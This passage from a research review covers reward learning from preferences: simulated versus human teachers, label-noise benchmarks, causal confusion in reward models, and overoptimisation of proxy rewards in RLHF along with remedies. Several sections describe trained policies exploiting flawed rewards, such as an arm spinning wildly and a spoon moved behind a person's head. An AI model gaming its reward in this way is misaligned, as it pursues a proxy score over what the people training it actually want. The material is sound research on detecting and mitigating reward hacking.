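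| Noisy | Follows the formula | β = 1, γ = 1 | A 73% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Picks the higher weighted total | β → ∞, γ = 0.9 | Always B, if γ = 0.5 |
| Mistaken | Picks the higher total, then flips the answer with probability ε | ε = 0.1 | A 90% of the time |
| Indifferent | Calls the clips equal if their totals differ by less than a threshold | Threshold rises with the policy's skill | "Equal", if the threshold is above 1 |
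| Skipping | Gives no answer if both totals are below a threshold | Threshold rises with the policy's skill | No answer, if the threshold is above 3 |

With B-Pref's milder discount of 0.9, the short-sighted teacher would still choose A in this example, by 2.43 to 2. But the benchmark's walking tasks use 50-step clips, in which the last seven steps carry more than half the weight.

The noisy and mistaken teachers err on different pairs. When one clip is five points better than the other, the noisy teacher picks the worse clip less than 1% of the time, while the mistaken teacher still picks it 10% of the time. For the indifferent and skipping teachers, the threshold is a tenth of the current policy's average score per clip. If the policy scores 400 points in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 20 points per 50-step clip, so the threshold is 2.

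Lee and colleagues tested an updated version of the 2017 method and a newer one, PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without reward, so that the earliest clips show varied behaviour. Both methods learned well from the perfect, indifferent and skipping teachers, but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. On the four-legged walking task, the indifferent and skipping teachers were more useful than the perfect one, possibly because a perfect teacher must pick a winner even when two clips are almost equal, and the reward model then treats a trivial difference as a firm preference.

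The algorithms of 2021 are also out of date, but researchers still use the simulated teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the five faults to a teacher that rates one clip at a time as good or bad.

### Tiny tasks that isolate one fault

When a simulated robot performs badly, the cause may be the teacher, the reward model, the training algorithm or a bug. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of tiny tasks to help separate such causes. The paper compares them to unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. Each task tests one ability or checks for one known fault, and runs fast enough to repeat many times.

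In one task, the agent can take a safe route to a goal worth 1 point or a shortcut with an even chance of losing 100 points. One older method of learning from demonstrations treats luck as though the demonstrator controlled it, and does badly here. A corrected version does well.

Two other tasks are identical except that each step gains a point in one and loses a point in the other. The agent should keep going in the first and stop as soon as possible in the second. Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of the same imitation algorithm. Two tended to keep going whatever the reward and the third tended to stop, so each passed one task and failed the other. An experimenter using only one of the tasks could have mistaken this bias for skill.

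The 2017 preference method succeeded or failed on these two tasks by luck. Every clip of a given length had the same total reward, so the comparisons contained no information, and the reward model kept its random starting values.

The most important finding for the design of preference learning was that repeated runs of the same method on the same task gave very different results, some at expert level and some little better than random. Freire and colleagues suggest that the clips shown to the teacher were too similar, because they came from a policy that was training on the reward model's current guesses. Suppose the agent happens to reach an excellent state that was not in the reward model's training data. The model gives it an arbitrary score, probably lower than that of a familiar, fairly good state. Training then steers the policy away from the excellent state, so the teacher gets no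 more clips of it and cannot correct the score.

The problem is worst when success is hard to find by chance. In one task, the agent must make ten correct two-way choices in a row, which a random agent does once in 1,024 attempts on average. Learning from comparisons did worse on this task than learning from demonstrations, which show the route.

To test their explanation, Freire and colleagues made the agent act at random 10% of the time while it gathered clips. It did about as well as before or much better on every task. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states also helped with the ten choices, but it hurt on two tasks with very many states, probably because the agent explored too much. These results come from one 2020 implementation, but the circular dependence can arise wherever the policy being trained also supplies the clips.

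### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, avoided this circularity by gathering all the comparisons in advance. They recorded a policy trained on the planted reward, replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones, so that the recordings ranged from good to terrible behaviour. A perfect teacher compared every pair among 40, 120 or 324 recordings, giving 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. A separate set of 60 recordings supplied 1,770 comparisons for testing the reward model.

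The table gives the results for the largest dataset, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the planted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: move a robot arm's tip to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding: bring food to a person's mouth | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching: scratch a spot on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

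As Gleave and colleagues warned, a bad policy can mean that the training algorithm failed, even though the learned reward was fine. Tien and colleagues checked for this by scoring the bad policy and the good one with the learned reward. In Reacher, the bad policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4, so the training had succeeded at maximising the wrong reward.

More data did not reliably improve the policy. In Reacher, test accuracy rose from 93.9% with the smallest dataset to 96.6% with the largest, but the planted reward that the policy earned fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

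Tien and colleagues attribute these failures to causal confusion, in which a reward model relies on something that accompanies high reward in the data but does not cause it. In most of the feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres, with the mouth at 0 and negative numbers in front of it. A reward of −|x| is highest at the mouth, while a reward of x keeps increasing behind it. The two are equal in front of the mouth, so recordings from the front cannot be used to tell them apart. Both are 0 at the mouth, but at +10, behind it, the first is −10 and the second is +10. The reward model had learned something like the second, so it rewarded the robot for moving the spoon behind the person's head.

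In the Reacher recordings, faster movement happened to correlate with slightly higher reward. The trained arm folded up and spun far faster than anything in the recordings.

The choice of inputs to the reward model also matters. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds, which have no effect on Reacher's planted reward, performance improved greatly. In the feeding task, removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the reward model used a relevant one incorrectly. Withholding relevant information made performance much worse. When the reward model had no information about where the food went, the resulting policy moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy with the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the planted reward.

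Faulty teachers made the problem worse. Reward models trained by the noisy and skipping teachers predicted test comparisons at least as well as those trained by the perfect teacher, but led to much worse policies. The EPIC distance was also misleading in the feeding task. On the data used for reward learning, the noisy teacher's reward was closer to the planted one (0.136) than the perfect teacher's was (0.165). On the states that the policies visited during training, the perfect teacher's reward was closer (0.130, against 0.164 for the noisy teacher's).

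Tien and colleagues tried two remedies. They collected new comparisons from the current policy over 50 rounds, as Christiano and colleagues recommend, but the policies stayed poor. They also penalised the agent for leaving familiar states, but the agent exploited errors in the penalty and did even worse.

Results were better on one task, HalfCheetah, where the planted reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was directly available to the reward model. With the two larger datasets, the good policy scored at least about as high under the learned reward as the policy trained on that reward. The experiments are from 2022 and used small networks, so the failure rates are unlikely to carry over to current systems. But they do show that trained reward models can have both low error and high regret, as Fluri and colleagues proved possible.

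Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) applied the protocol to pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway driving in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. They score a learned reward by how closely its ranking of 500 recorded episodes matches the planted reward's ranking. The recordings come from policies at various stages of training on the planted reward, so the score may miss errors in states that only a policy trained on the learned reward would reach.

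### Mistakes that follow a pattern

B-Pref's mistaken teacher flips each label with the same probability, which researchers call uniform noise. Several later methods try to find and remove such errors. One of them, RIME (2024), discards or flips labels that strongly contradict the reward model's prediction. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested whether this still works when the chance of a mistake depends on what the clips contain.

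In one version, the teacher makes more mistakes when two clips look alike. In another, it makes mistakes on the pairs the reward model is least certain about. A third version combines the two. The table shows the average final reward with RIME over five runs, with 10% and 40% of labels wrong.

| Where the errors fall | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Walker, 10% | Walker, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
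| Anywhere (uniform) | 652 | 309 | 848 | 120 |
| Similar clips | 585 | 270 | 777 | 360 |
| Pairs the reward model is unsure of | 550 | 2 | 918 | 113 |
| Similar clips and unsure pairs combined | 562 | 0 | 762 | 170 |

Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations often above 100 points, so small differences in the table mean little. This variation is too small to explain the collapse in HalfCheetah at 40%.

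RIME's rule suggests why errors on uncertain pairs are hard to remove. If the reward model gives A a 90% chance of winning, the penalty is −ln 0.1 = 2.3 for wrongly labeling B the winner and 0.1 for the correct label. If the model gives A only a 55% chance, the penalties are 0.8 and 0.6, so the wrong label's penalty is only slightly higher.

Methods with no defence against noise often did better than RIME. Across the noise types and rates, RIME was not the best of four methods in 94% of cases in HalfCheetah, 63% in Walker and 56% in a four-legged walking task. A method that does well under uniform noise may therefore handle only that kind of mistake.

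Errors on uncertain pairs are better seen as a stress test than as a model of people, since a human teacher does not know which of the reward model's predictions are uncertain. Errors on similar clips are more realistic, and they can be fairly harmless. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model, which can judge pictures, as the teacher in a pole-balancing task. It mislabelled 45.8% of pairs, but the agent still learned, with a final reward of −201, compared with −2,237 under uniform noise at the same rate. Most of the teacher's mistakes were between nearly identical pictures, where a wrong answer does little harm, so the percentage of wrong labels is a poor guide to the damage they do.

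### Teams of reliable and adversarial teachers

Mistakes can also depend on which teacher is answering. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of teachers in which some follow the planted reward, some answer at random, and some systematically favour the worse clip. Each teacher labels different pairs, so the learner cannot take a majority vote on any pair.

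Their method learns one reward model for the whole team and a trust value α for each teacher. It predicts that a teacher prefers clip 1 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[R₁ − R₂])),

where R₁ and R₂ are the learned totals. A positive α means the learner follows the teacher, and an α near zero means it mostly ignores the teacher. A negative α reverses the teacher's answers. Someone who reliably picks the worse clip is informative once the learner knows to do the opposite.

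With three reliable teachers and one adversary, PEBBLE barely learned to sweep an object into a hole. The new method succeeded about 85% of the time, and RIME about half as often. RIME judges labels one at a time and was not designed for a teacher who is consistently wrong, so the comparison mainly shows the value of recording who gave each answer. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, training with two reliable and three random teachers led to a reward of 263. Replacing one random teacher with an adversary raised it to 533.

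The method's predicted probabilities stay the same if the signs of the learned reward and every trust value are all reversed, an ambiguity of the kind Skalse and colleagues describe. Hosseini and colleagues resolve it by starting with equal trust in every teacher and a reward model that scores all clips equally, so that the first update follows the majority. In a test without a policy, the learner found the correct sign in all 200 runs with three reliable teachers and one adversary, and in none of 200 runs with one reliable teacher and three adversaries. When the reward model started from large random values, the learner found the correct sign in only 36% of runs, even with the reliable majority.

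These experiments plant a single reward for all the teachers, so any teacher who consistently opposes it counts as an adversary. A person who sincerely wanted the opposite of what most others wanted would give the same answers as an adversary, and the method would reverse those answers too.

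## Simulated teachers compared with real people

An experimenter who simulates a flawed teacher has to guess what mistakes people make. To check the guess, researchers can run the same method once with simulated labels and once with human labels, then score both agents on the hidden reward. If the agent trained on human labels does worse, the people may have made random mistakes, or they may have been pursuing a different goal. Collecting more labels can average out random mistakes but can't correct for a different goal.

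### Human labels in the 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then showed them several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. The contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. They could choose a clip, call the two equal, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the software dropped the pair.

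On the simulated robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, so at the low end 700 human labels worked about as well as 350 simulated ones. In most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 simulated labels.

People did better than the simulated teacher on two tasks, Ant and Enduro. In Ant, a four-legged robot learns to walk. People were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which helped more than a similar bonus in the hidden reward. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely passes another car. The simulated teacher follows the game's score, so it gives little credit for almost passing one. People rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and their agent outscored one trained directly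 on the game's score.

In the puzzle game Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

These gaps are all rough estimates. Each human result comes from a single run, while the simulated results average three or five runs. One author, rather than a contractor, labelled two of the robot tasks. The contractors also worked at uneven rates, so their labels could cluster in one stage of the agent's training. A simulated teacher avoids this problem because it answers instantly, so part of the human disadvantage may come from scheduling rather than judgement.

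### Slips and different aims

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, repeated the comparison on nine Atari games. Their agent first imitated an expert's play and then learned from preferences. Contractors labelled up to 6,800 pairs per game, about nine hours of work at the study's rate of 750 labels an hour. Human labels outperformed simulated ones only in Beamrider. Human labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about equally well in most of the other games.

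The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, so B-Pref's mistaken teacher, which flips 10% of its labels, is at the upper end of the human range. Ibarz and colleagues made the simulated teacher mislabel pairs at several rates. At the human rates, the mistakes mattered little in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare. Both Atari studies allowed for mistakes when fitting the reward model by assuming that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, and so gets even the most obvious choice wrong 5% of the time.

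In Pong and Breakout, the contractors gave priority to hitting the ball, while the games count only points. This difference, rather than random mistakes, explains the poor results. The learned reward sometimes favored dropping the ball, because the game then restarted with an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying. The agent trained on these labels became passive.

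The contractors seem to have coached the agent, although they were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. Rewarding partial progress had worked well in Enduro, but here it often backfired. The labels show that contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. These preferences created spots where the agent got stuck repeating the same fruitless moves instead of exploring.

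A simulated teacher that flips labels at random can reproduce people's slips but not their coaching. To reproduce the coaching, an experimenter would have to give the teacher a different reward function from the one used for grading, and would need to know what people tend to reward in each game.

### What people compare in a clip

A person and a simulated teacher can also disagree when they want the same outcome. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compares labels from both kinds of teacher on the same pairs of three-second clips, and reports high rates of disagreement on all of its tasks. In one pair, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. It gets closer in one clip but ends up flipped over. The simulated teacher preferred that clip because the robot got closer, while the human preferred the other.

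The human choice makes sense to anyone who thinks about what happens next, since a robot on its back is unlikely to reach the goal. Most simulated teachers ignore what happens after the clip. They add up the rewards earned during it, a total that researchers call the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour in a clip departs from the best available course. They call this departure regret, a narrower use of the word than the policy regret in earlier sections. In a task without chance, the regret of a clip is

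regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the highest total reward that the agent could still collect from a given position. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to regret in place of reward, with the lower-regret clip more likely to win.

Suppose a robot in a corridor loses one point per step until it reaches an exit five steps to its left. A coin worth one point lies one step to its right. Fetching the coin would take two extra steps, so the robot scores highest by going straight to the exit. In clip A, the robot takes two steps towards the exit. In clip B, it takes two steps to the right and picks up the coin on the way.

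| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip | −2 | −1 |
| Best total still available at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Best total available at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |
| Chance of being chosen, by partial return | 27% | 73% |
| Chance of being chosen, by regret | 95% | 5% |

Both teachers have the same reward function, but they usually give opposite answers. A learner that assumes partial return would infer from the second teacher's labels that walking left is rewarding in itself.

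The two models agree when both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task, provided chance plays no part. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet this condition if the conversation stops there. The dispute therefore matters most for clips cut from longer behaviour, which the game and robot experiments use.

When outcomes depend on chance, regret measures the quality of a decision rather than its result. Someone who wins the lottery has a high partial return but still made a poor bet by buying the ticket. Regret-based labels are therefore more informative in theory, because they can show whether a gamble is worth taking, which even error-free comparisons by partial return cannot. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10, and the alternative is a certain 0. A teacher who goes by regret ranks both outcomes of the gamble above the safe option.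 If the win were worth only 9 points, the same teacher would rank both below it. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, whether or not the teacher makes random errors.

They tested the two models with synthetic and human labels. In the synthetic experiments, each model learned from labels it had generated itself, so each described its teacher correctly. The regret model still led to better policies with the same amount of data. This result concerns how informative the labels are and gives no evidence about how people choose.

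In the human experiment, people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared clips from a delivery game on a grid of roads. The regret model predicted their choices better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned with the regret model led to policies that scored better on the game's own reward. In grid tasks that can end early, partial return also did catastrophically badly without a special correction, because its predictions don't change when a constant is added to the reward at every step. This happened with both synthetic and human labels.

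The regret model also makes the demanding assumption that people can recognise the best course when they see it, which is less plausible for a task that the labeller does not know well. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either by decisions or by outcomes, and that training or the design of the labelling screen can push them towards one or the other. The maze example fits this suspicion. Kim and colleagues did the labelling themselves, following written rules. One rule was to mark down a robot that had fallen or was heading the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal. Some of the disagreement they measured is therefore between two sets of instructions.

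The 2023 follow-up on mistaking advantage for reward showed that wrongly assuming the partial return model of preferences does not always harm the policy. A test that scores only behaviour may therefore miss the mistake.

### Whether rankings and scores carry over

Researchers may use a simulated teacher to predict how well a method will do with people, or only which of several methods will do best. The evidence better supports using it to rank methods, though rankings do not always hold either.

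Kim and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They trained three kinds of reward model on simulated and human labels. The first is simple and scores each moment separately, as in the 2017 method. The second also takes into account what happened earlier in the clip. The third, Preference Transformer, does this too, and can give some moments more weight than others, because people react strongly to striking events. They then used the same algorithm to train a policy on each learned reward, from recorded behaviour alone.

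The table shows average results over eight runs. For the maze and walking tasks, scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. For the robot arm, the table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Tasks | Teacher | Simple model | Model with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Simulated | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
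| Walking and hopping | Simulated | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Walking and hopping | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Simulated | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Scores were lower with human labels than with simulated ones in eight of the nine comparisons, but the size of the drop varied widely. The simple model scored 17 points lower on the walking and hopping tasks, while Preference Transformer scored almost 4 points higher. A researcher therefore can't predict the score with human labels by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated one.

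In the maze and robot-arm tasks, the three models ranked in the same order with simulated and human labels. In the walking and hopping tasks, the model with memory came first with simulated labels and Preference Transformer came first with human labels. This reversal depends on one of the four datasets, which mixes expert and half-trained behaviour by a one-legged hopping robot. On that dataset, the model with memory led Preference Transformer by 86 to 39 with simulated labels and trailed it by 39 to 69 with human labels. Without that dataset, Preference Transformer leads by 93.8 to 85.5 with simulated labels and by 88.6 to 81.8 with human labels. Scores on the dataset also had standard deviations of about 30 to 40 points across runs, so the reversal is weak evidence that the teacher changes which model is best.

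The size of a method's lead changes more between simulated and human teachers than the ranking does. In the maze, Preference Transformer led the model with memory by 11 points when the teacher was simulated and by 25 when it was human. The simulated teacher weights every moment in a clip equally, as the two simpler models assume, so its labels don't test those models on the unequal weighting found in people's labels.

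The maze figures are less trustworthy than the others because of a bug in the benchmark, unrelated to the teachers, that An, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. The recorded behaviour comes from episodes with randomly chosen goals, but the test always uses the same goal. When they made the test goals random as well, scores for the algorithm that Kim and colleagues had used fell from 55–66 to 2–15, even with the true reward. The original maze score was therefore a poor measure of whether an agent had learned the task in the recordings.

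An and colleagues left the maze out of their comparison. Their method, DPPO, skips the reward model and moves the policy towards the actions in preferred clips. They compared it with Preference Transformer combined with either of two algorithms for learning from recorded data, IQL and CQL. With human labels, the average scores on the walking, running and hopping tasks were 78.8 for DPPO, 67.8 for the IQL version and 62.2 for the CQL version. With simulated labels, DPPO and the IQL version did about as well as they had with human labels. The CQL version, already last, did much worse, so the order stayed the same.

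Simulated labels are not always easier to learn from than human labels. The two versions of Preference Transformer used the same type of reward model, but only the version with CQL performed worse when simulated labels replaced human ones. The effect of changing the teacher can therefore depend on the algorithm that trains the policy, even though that algorithm doesn't use the teacher's labels directly.

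Studies disagree about which teacher is more useful, even on the same dataset. On recordings of the hopping robot's early training, Kim and colleagues' simple model scored 62.8 with simulated labels and 11.6 with human ones. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found even large numbers of simulated labels ineffective on this dataset and used Kim and colleagues' human labels instead.

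The VOTP method needs only about ten labelled pairs. It uses a model pretrained on videos to find similar clips and copies the labels to thousands of unlabelled pairs. On four walking and hopping datasets, three with simulated labels and one with human labels, it averaged 92.8, almost the same as training on the true reward (93.6). On the three simulated datasets, a rival method called LiRE averaged 95.8 and VOTP 93.4, a small difference given how much the runs varied. On the human-labelled dataset, VOTP scored 91.1 and LiRE 52.1, which accounts for all of VOTP's overall lead. The human labels may not be the cause of that gap, because the dataset changed along with the teacher.

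Luu and colleagues also tested VOTP on a real robot arm with human labels. With ten labelled pairs, the arm opened a drawer in seven of ten attempts, compared with five for a method that used only the labelled pairs. On a simulated drawer task with ten simulated labels, the success rate was 71% with VOTP and 36% with the other method. VOTP's lead was smaller on the real arm, but ten attempts are too few to measure it precisely.

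An and colleagues ran a small, related check with language models. They trained a model to predict human preferences from 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, then used it to fine-tune a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, once with DPPO and once with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The predictor gave the DPPO version an average score of 4.52 and the PPO version 4.34. Crowd workers then compared each version with the original model on 300 prompts, with three people voting on each. They preferred the DPPO version to the original 69.7% of the time and the PPO version to the original 66.7% of the time.

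The crowd workers and the predictor ranked the two methods in the same order, but the difference in the workers' judgments was nine prompts out of 300, which chance could easily produce. The criteria also differed slightly, since the predictor had learned from comparisons about both helpfulness and harmlessness, while the workers judged only helpfulness.

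## A reward model in place of human judgement

Chatbots have no built-in score, as games and robot simulators do, so an experimenter who wants a planted target has to supply one. Gao and colleagues took a reward model that OpenAI had already trained on human comparisons, called it the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. Researchers have since used the same design to test many remedies for overoptimisation.

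### How the experiment works

1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) writes pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, scores both answers in each pair, and the software labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gives 100,000 labelled pairs, of which 10,000 are held out for testing.
3. The experimenter trains a smaller reward model, the proxy, on the labels. Gao and colleagues trained proxies of many sizes, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
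4. The experimenter optimises the policy against the proxy and records the gold score along the way. The gold score has no influence on this step.

Gao and colleagues optimised the policy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the software returns the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n involves no further training, and a formula gives its KL divergence from the original policy:

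KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is 0 for n = 1, about 1.4 for n = 10 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

### Two laws of overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the original policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. They then looked for a formula that would predict the gold score from d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted well:

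- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. Both depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives these values:

| d | KL divergence | n | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
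| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 148 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score from 22,000 is no better than choosing it from six, and choosing it from 24 million is on average no better than picking an answer at random. The proxy score of the chosen answer rises throughout.

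With the same coefficients, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks much later, at d = e³ ≈ 20, or a KL divergence of about 400. The fitted coefficients differ between the two methods, so this is not a prediction, but reinforcement learning did use far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

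Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several on their data, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for them. However, they proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of an experiment up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the only score a developer normally sees.

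Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as answers far longer than any it was trained on. This is how the error-regret mismatch described earlier can arise in a language model. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score. More optimisation would still raise the gold score, but only by half as much as the proxy score.

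Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. In the example, halving β would double the peak gold score to 2 but move the peak to d = 4. Reaching that peak by best-of-n would take 24 million answers per prompt, so a better proxy may be of little use without a more efficient way to optimise against it.

### Data and the KL penalty

Proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but more data helped above that threshold. Training once on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the effect of data.

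Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula for how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the highest gold score each could reach by best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. The peak score followed a straight line against √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A plain log M explained 99.0%, so these results are not enough to choose between the two logarithmic formulas for this proxy.

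Either way, returns diminish steeply. If the √(log M) formula held indefinitely, going from 300,000 to about 1.2 billion comparisons would bring only as much improvement as going from 600 to 300,000.

Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a simplified model in which gold scores follow a normal distribution. In this model, a policy with KL divergence K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, which explains why the gold score at first rises roughly in proportion to d. The number of comparisons, M, sets a second limit, roughly proportional to √(log M). A developer should therefore let the KL divergence grow in proportion to log M, because a smaller divergence wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

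In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. Policies with the same KL divergence had about the same gold score whether or not they had trained with a penalty, so the penalty only made them settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which made the penalised policies look better than they were. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

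### Remedies tested on the gold score

An experimenter can test a remedy by running the same training with and without it and comparing the gold scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles this way. An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same job. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, each with different random starting values and a different data order. They hoped that when one proxy gave a high score in error, the other four would not.

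The five proxy scores were combined in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty was the variance of the five scores times a constant, often 0.5. If a sound answer gets 3.5 from every proxy, and a flawed one gets 3 from four of them and 8 from the fifth, the flawed answer has the higher average (4 against 3.5). It scores lower than the sound answer under the other two methods, taking the constant as 0.5.

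| Rule | Sound answer | Flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.5 | 4 |
| Lowest | 3.5 | 3 |
| Average minus 0.5 × variance | 3.5 | 2 |

Only averaging favours the flawed answer. In best-of-n tests with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the mean result from a single proxy. When Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers, the gain was about 75%. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation in either case, but averaging did when the labels were noisy.

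Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single proxy, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. If a developer retrains the proxy on fresh labels over k rounds, the gold score should rise by βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, four rounds would raise the score from 4.2 to 7.7.

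In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with 1,000 new comparisons in each. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero even at high divergence. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. The paper shows the gains as curves, without an overall percentage.

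The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original version in each round. Policies that continued training from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation.

Part of this improvement probably comes from more data. The first proxy had only 1,000 comparisons, below the threshold that Gao and colleagues found, while the fourth had 4,000 when the data were pooled. But proxies trained on just the newest 1,000 also did much better than the first, so comparisons of the current policy's answers help too.

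The off-policy correction described earlier reweights the old comparisons rather than collecting new labels, which are expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports its results mainly as a win rate, the share of prompts on which the gold model scores the policy's answer above a reference answer. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correction raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%.

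The reweighting accounts for only part of this gain. The method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate single-run comparison, the average gold score was −8.62 with standard training, −7.71 with the new penalty but no reweighting, and −7.28 with the full method. The penalty change alone therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement.

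In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) keep the proxy the same and change how the policy learns from it. In their training method, the policy generates several answers to each prompt. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. An answer's difference from the average is called its advantage. If the proxy scores a bad answer above the average, training reinforces that answer.

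For each answer, the method calculates Δ, the smallest change to the proxy's final layer that would move the answer to the other side of the average. It multiplies the answer's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a chosen tolerance. With ε = 0.2, an answer with Δ = 2 keeps 90% of its advantage and one with Δ = 0.25 keeps 20%. An answer with Δ = 0.1 gets a multiplier of −1, so training pushes the policy in the opposite direction.

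The table compares win rates for both remedies on tests that used the same 8-billion-parameter gold model. The chatbot tests differed slightly because the off-policy experiments used a version limited to short answers.

| Policy and task | Standard training, off-policy paper | Off-policy correction | Standard training, advantage-sign paper | Advantage-sign method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
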